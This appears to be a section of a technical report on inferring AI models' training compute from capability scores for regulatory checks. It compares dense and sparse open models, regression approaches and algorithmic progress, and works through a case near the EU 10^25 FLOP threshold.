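### Recent open models

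The practical design depends on which models are available. The table lists open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 for which Epoch AI gives both a training compute figure and a value on its capabilities index. Only Gemma 3 27B is dense. Parameter counts are in billions. The confidence grade "Confident" stands for a factor of 3, and "Likely" stands for a factor of 10.

| Model | Released | Active / total parameters | FLOP, × 10^24 | Grade | Index |
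|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 27B (dense)** | Mar 2025 | 27 / 27 | 2.3 | Confident | 131.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 37 / 671 | 3.5 | Confident | 139.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | Mar 2025 | 37 / 671 | 3.3 | Confident | 137.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 17 / 400 | 2.2 | Likely | 133.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | 17 / 109 | 4.1 | Likely | 130.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | Apr 2025 | 22 / 235 | 4.8 | Likely | 139.6 |
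| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 37 / 671 | 4.0 | Confident | 142.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 32 / 1,000 | 3.0 | Confident | 140.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | Jul 2025 | 22 / 235 | 4.8 | Likely | 145.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 5 / 117 | 4.9 | Confident | 140.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | Sep 2025 | 32 / 355 | 4.4 | Likely | 141.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 32 / 1,000 | 4.2 | Likely | 146.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 37 / 671 | 4.2 | Likely | 146.6 |
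| GLM-4.7 | Dec 2025 | 32 / 355 | 4.4 | Likely | 143.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 32 / 1,000 | 5.8 | Likely | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 49 / 1,600 | 9.7 | Likely | 149.7 |

The list is not exhaustive, but few dense models have both a compute figure and an index value. Mistral Small 3 has only a compute figure, Magistral Small has only an index value, and Google's Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, has neither. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, also from Epoch AI, explains that staff prioritise frontier models, so coverage of smaller ones is patchier. This is one reason for the shortage, since recent dense models tend to be small.

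Gemma 3 scores almost 19 points below DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the index. Ho and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9.2 points within model families, and the Llama 3.1 models in the same data give 9.3. An investigator with a suspect model at 145 would therefore have to extend a dense curve 14 points beyond its last model, or about 33-fold in compute.

The compute figures were also estimated in different ways. By the simple rule, 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120b would mean about 160 trillion training tokens, several times any published count. The figure was probably calculated from chip time and may include reinforcement learning. The scores change too, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive. The score for the July version of Qwen3-235B shifted by 0.9 points between two editions, equivalent to a factor of 1.24 in compute.

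### Do the two groups separate?

The comparison group is the 14 entries in the same data for dense models released between April 2024 and March 2025, which include Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, Gemma 2 and 3, Phi-3-medium, Phi-4, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large 2. These models used 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP on average (geometric mean) and scored 124.4. The 15 sparse models above used 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 141.6.

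After adjusting for the small difference in compute, the sparse models are 15.8 points ahead, which corresponds to about 52 times as much compute. No experiment has measured a leverage close to 52. But the sparse models are a year newer on average, so the gap includes a year of other progress. The conversion from points to compute is also uncertain. With the lowest and highest rates that Ho and colleagues found in individual Llama families, the gap would be from 26-fold to nearly 290-fold.

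Models released at about the same time give a fairer comparison. For each pair, the apparent leverage is

10^(score difference / 9.2) × dense FLOP / sparse FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.0 with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2024, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 127.5 with 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the same month. The 5.6-point difference corresponds to a factor of 4.0 in compute. Llama also used 2.1 times as much compute, so the apparent leverage is 8.4.

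| Sparse model | Dense model | Apparent leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B, April 2024 | Llama 3-70B, April 2024 | 2.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, April 2024 | Llama 3-8B, April 2024 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Llama 3.3 70B, December 2024 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Phi-4, December 2024 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, April 2025 | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 | 0.5 |
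| Qwen3-235B, April 2025 | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 | 4.1 |

The geometric mean across the seven pairs is 1.7, well below what controlled experiments find for modern designs. Contemporary dense and sparse models therefore overlap. This is weak evidence, because the pairs reuse the same few models and the FLOP figures for some dense models omit other sources of their capability. Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on text that other models generated, for example. The score intervals are also wide. The interval for DeepSeek-V3 runs from 129.4 to 139.0, which corresponds to an 11-fold range of compute.

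### A regression and why it may fail

A regression could in principle separate sparsity from progress over time:

log10 C = β0 + β1 · S + β2 · log10 A + β3 · t + error.

C is the training compute, S the index value, A the activation ratio (1 for a dense model) and t the release date in years. The coefficients have direct meanings:

- β1 is the compute that one more point costs. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase, it should be about 0.11.
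- β2 measures the effect of sparsity. If leverage is a power of the activation ratio, A^(−β2), then a leverage of 5 at a ratio of 3.5% means a β2 of 0.48, and a leverage of 11 means 0.72.
- β3 measures progress. A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score makes it −0.48, and a sixfold fall makes it −0.78.

An investigator would enter the suspect model's score, activation ratio and date to estimate its compute. But β2 and β3 are hard to estimate from public models, because nearly all the sparse ones are new and nearly all the dense ones are old. The data therefore mostly show the total gap of 52-fold, or 1.7 in log10. If a typical sparse model has an activation ratio of 5%, a β2 of 0.95 with threefold yearly progress explains that gap as well as a β2 of 0.72 with sixfold progress. Separating the two explanations requires new dense models, such as Gemma 3, or old sparse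 ones, such as Mixtral 8x22B, and there are too few of these to do it reliably.

The developers differ as well. DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM) account for ten of the 15 sparse entries and none of the dense ones. Meta and Google account for nine of the 14 dense entries. If DeepSeek has better data than Meta, the effect of that data will appear in the regression as an effect of sparsity.

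With a term for each developer, only Meta and Alibaba would inform the comparison between dense and sparse models, because only they have models in both groups. Alibaba's sparse Qwen3-235B scored 10.5 points more than its dense Qwen2.5-72B, released seven months earlier, with 1.6 times less compute. This gives an apparent leverage of 23, or about 8 after adjusting for sixfold yearly progress. For Meta, the same calculation from Llama 3.3 70B gives about 7 for Llama 4 Maverick and 2 for Llama 4 Scout. These figures are closer to the results of the controlled experiments, but they come from three comparisons and depend on the assumed rate of progress.

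Training after the initial run causes a further problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same parameter counts as the original DeepSeek-V3 and 1.3 times the recorded compute, yet it came out eleven months later and scored 13.6 points higher. After allowing for the extra compute, that gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 24, and none of it came from a change in active parameters. Much of it probably comes from teaching the model to reason at length before answering. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the best index value has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute of frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. That growth alone should add 6.4 points a year. The regression therefore needs another term for reasoning models, which would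 apply to most of the recent sparse models.

A more workable approach is to take β2 from controlled experiments (between 0.48 and 0.72 for models like DeepSeek-V3) and estimate only the other coefficients from public models. The sparsity term would then have the experiments' uncertainty about scale, but differences between developers could no longer distort it.

### Algorithmic progress as a rival explanation

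A gap between declared and imputed compute may exist only because the suspect model is newer than the baseline. How much of the gap this explains depends on the yearly rate of progress, for which Ho and colleagues give several estimates. The last column shows the 52-fold gap between the two groups divided by one year's progress.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a given capability | Years of progress equal to a leverage of 7 | Gap left to explain |
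|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slope from all models, most capable models | 2.7-fold | 2.0 | 19 |
| Rate assumed by Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.8 | 17 |
| Ho and colleagues, slope from all models, most efficient models | 3.5-fold | 1.6 | 15 |
| Ho and colleagues, distilled models included | 5-fold | 1.2 | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 1.1 | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9-fold | 0.9 | 6 |
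| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison of similar models (median) | 10-fold | 0.8 | 5 |

The lower estimates come from fitting one slope of capability against compute to all models instead of to single families. Ho and colleagues warn that this slope is too steep because compute and algorithms improved together, so the fit attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute and underestimates the rate of progress. Their direct comparisons reached higher values, ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, but they consider that method unreliable. They point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Naively treating that as one month's progress would imply a 5^12-fold gain per year.

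Progress of 50-fold a year, the top of the range for the central estimate, would explain the whole gap without any contribution from sparsity. Controlled experiments rule out the possibility that sparsity has no effect, but the public data alone do not.

An investigator who uses a baseline no more than a few months older than the suspect model can avoid correcting twice for the switch to sparse models, once as progress and once as leverage. At sixfold progress a year, a three-month gap amounts to a factor of about 1.6.

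### One decision worked through

Suppose a developer declares that a new model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The model has an activation ratio of 3.5% and a granularity of 7, like DeepSeek-V3, and it scores as well as dense models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between these two figures.

At the declared compute, the Ling team's formula gives a leverage of 11. Dividing 2 × 10^25 by 11 gives 1.8 × 10^24, which is close to the declared figure. If leverage stops growing at the scale of the team's experiments, it is closer to 5, and the imputed figure is 4 × 10^24, twice the declared one. If the model is actually dense, there is no leverage to divide by, and the tenfold gap remains.

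The age of the baseline changes these figures as much as the leverage does:

| Assumption about the model | Current baseline | Baseline a year old, threefold progress | Baseline a year old, sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, leverage 11 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 6.1 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| Sparse, leverage 5 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |
| Dense | 2.0 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

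With an outdated baseline, a dense model could have a gap of only 1.7 times, small enough to ignore.

Whether a gap counts as a compute anomaly depends on how much scores vary among models with honestly reported compute. After adjusting for compute, the scores of the 14 dense models have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, equivalent to a factor of 3.7 in compute. The twofold gap is about half a standard deviation, which is within ordinary variation, while the tenfold gap is 1.8 standard deviations. If the variation is roughly normal, about one in 25 dense models with honestly reported compute would score as if it had used at least ten times that compute.

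Phi-4 is one of them: the dense group's average implies 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for its score, which is 17 times the actual figure of 9.3 × 10^23. An inspector who treated a tenfold gap as proof of a hidden training run would have wrongly accused Microsoft.

The tenfold gap justifies asking the developer questions, and the architecture is the easiest thing to check. If the weights are public, the configuration file shows whether the model is sparse. The implied token count is a second check. With 40 billion active parameters, the declared compute implies 8 trillion training tokens and the estimate at a leverage of 5 implies 17 trillion, both ordinary. If the model were dense, it would have needed 83 trillion, more than twice the largest count that developers of similar models have published.

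If the weights are private, an inspector has only the developer's declaration that the model is sparse. A developer who trained a dense model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP but declared less could call it sparse to explain the whole gap between the declared compute and the compute inferred from its capability. The inspector should ask to see the weights, or at least their shapes, before applying any leverage.

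### The case for and against separate baselines

The best argument for separate baselines is that a baseline of old dense models makes honest developers of sparse models look dishonest, while one of recent models, which are now nearly all sparse, fails to catch dishonest developers of dense ones. Sparsity has a sevenfold effect, and it takes minutes to check whether a released model is dense or sparse, so it makes little sense to ignore the difference.

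But the public data can't support two curves. The dense curve would end at about 131 on the index, and any suspect near the frontier scores far above that. Splitting the collection also leaves fewer models for measuring everything else, and other differences between models can be much larger than the one between dense and sparse. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025, after an estimated 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP of training. A month later, the updated DeepSeek-V3 scored 137.1 with 3.3 × 10^24, reaching nearly the same score with 115 times less compute. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's design, and its compute estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10, but no plausible leverage explains a gap that large. Dividing models into two kinds is also crude, because leverage varies continuously with the activation ratio.

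The objections apply more to fitting two curves than to treating dense and sparse models differently. A single curve in dense-equivalent compute, fitted to models released within a few months of the suspect, uses all the available data and still gives separate estimates for a dense and a sparse suspect. Errors in the leverage formula largely cancel if the suspect is sparse, because most of the baseline is sparse too, but they don't if it is dense. There are also too few recent dense models to check the dense estimate against public data.
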